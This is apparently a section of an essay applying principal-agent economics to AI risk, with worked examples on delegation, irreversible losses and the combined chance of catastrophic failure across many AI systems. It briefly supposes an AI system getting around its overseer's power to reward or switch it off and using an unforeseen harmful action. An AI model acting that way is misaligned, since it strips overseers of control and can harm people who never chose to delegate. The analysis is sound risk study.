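### Enforcement and losses that cannot be undone

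Economists usually assume that a court will enforce whatever the principal and agent agree. An overseer of AI is in one way better placed, because she can set the system's rewards and switch it off without asking a court. These powers last only as long as the system cannot get around them, which is Armstrong's point about institutions. Carlier and Davidson argue that people would stop using AI systems that they could not hold to their instructions, so enforcement should work wherever people use AI. This assumes that people notice the problem in time and can still stop. Competition might also keep companies from stopping if each fears losing business to rivals that carry on.

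The models also deal mostly with modest losses, after which the principal can try again. Suppose the claims overseer has 100 backlogs. She gets 2 for each one she does herself, 6 for each one the AI does honestly and −10 if the AI uses X. The first time it uses X, she notices and forbids it. If she delegates every backlog, at worst she gets −10 once and 6 the other 99 times, a total of 584. Doing them all herself would give her 200, so she should delegate however likely X is. Being unaware of X loses her at most 16 out of a possible 600, less than 3%.

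Now suppose that X ruins the company, so that she gets −10 and there are no more backlogs. If the AI uses X on the first backlog, she ends up with −10 instead of 200. Delegating everything is worthwhile only if the chance of X is below about 2.6% per backlog, compared with 25% when there is only one. X does the same immediate harm in both cases, but with 100 backlogs she also loses everything she would have earned later.

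This may explain how Hanson can be right that everyday life is full of unawareness without being right about AI. People can be unaware of a great deal and still get by if they survive their surprises and learn from them. His expectation that losses grow in proportion to the work is also reasonable when each failure is separate and the principal can recover, but not when a single failure can end the whole arrangement.

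Part of the loss may also fall on people who never chose to delegate. In the claims example, the overseer's −10 might not include what the claimants lose by giving up valid claims. Economists measure agency losses by what the principal loses, so this measure would leave out most of the damage from an accident that harmed everyone.

Another comment on Armstrong's reply distinguishes the average AI system from the worst one. Hanson asks whether smarter agents are worse for their principals on average. If one failure could irreversibly harm everybody, the chance that at least one system fails matters more than the average. Suppose 100 companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of such a failure. Each company might reasonably think its own risk is small, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.
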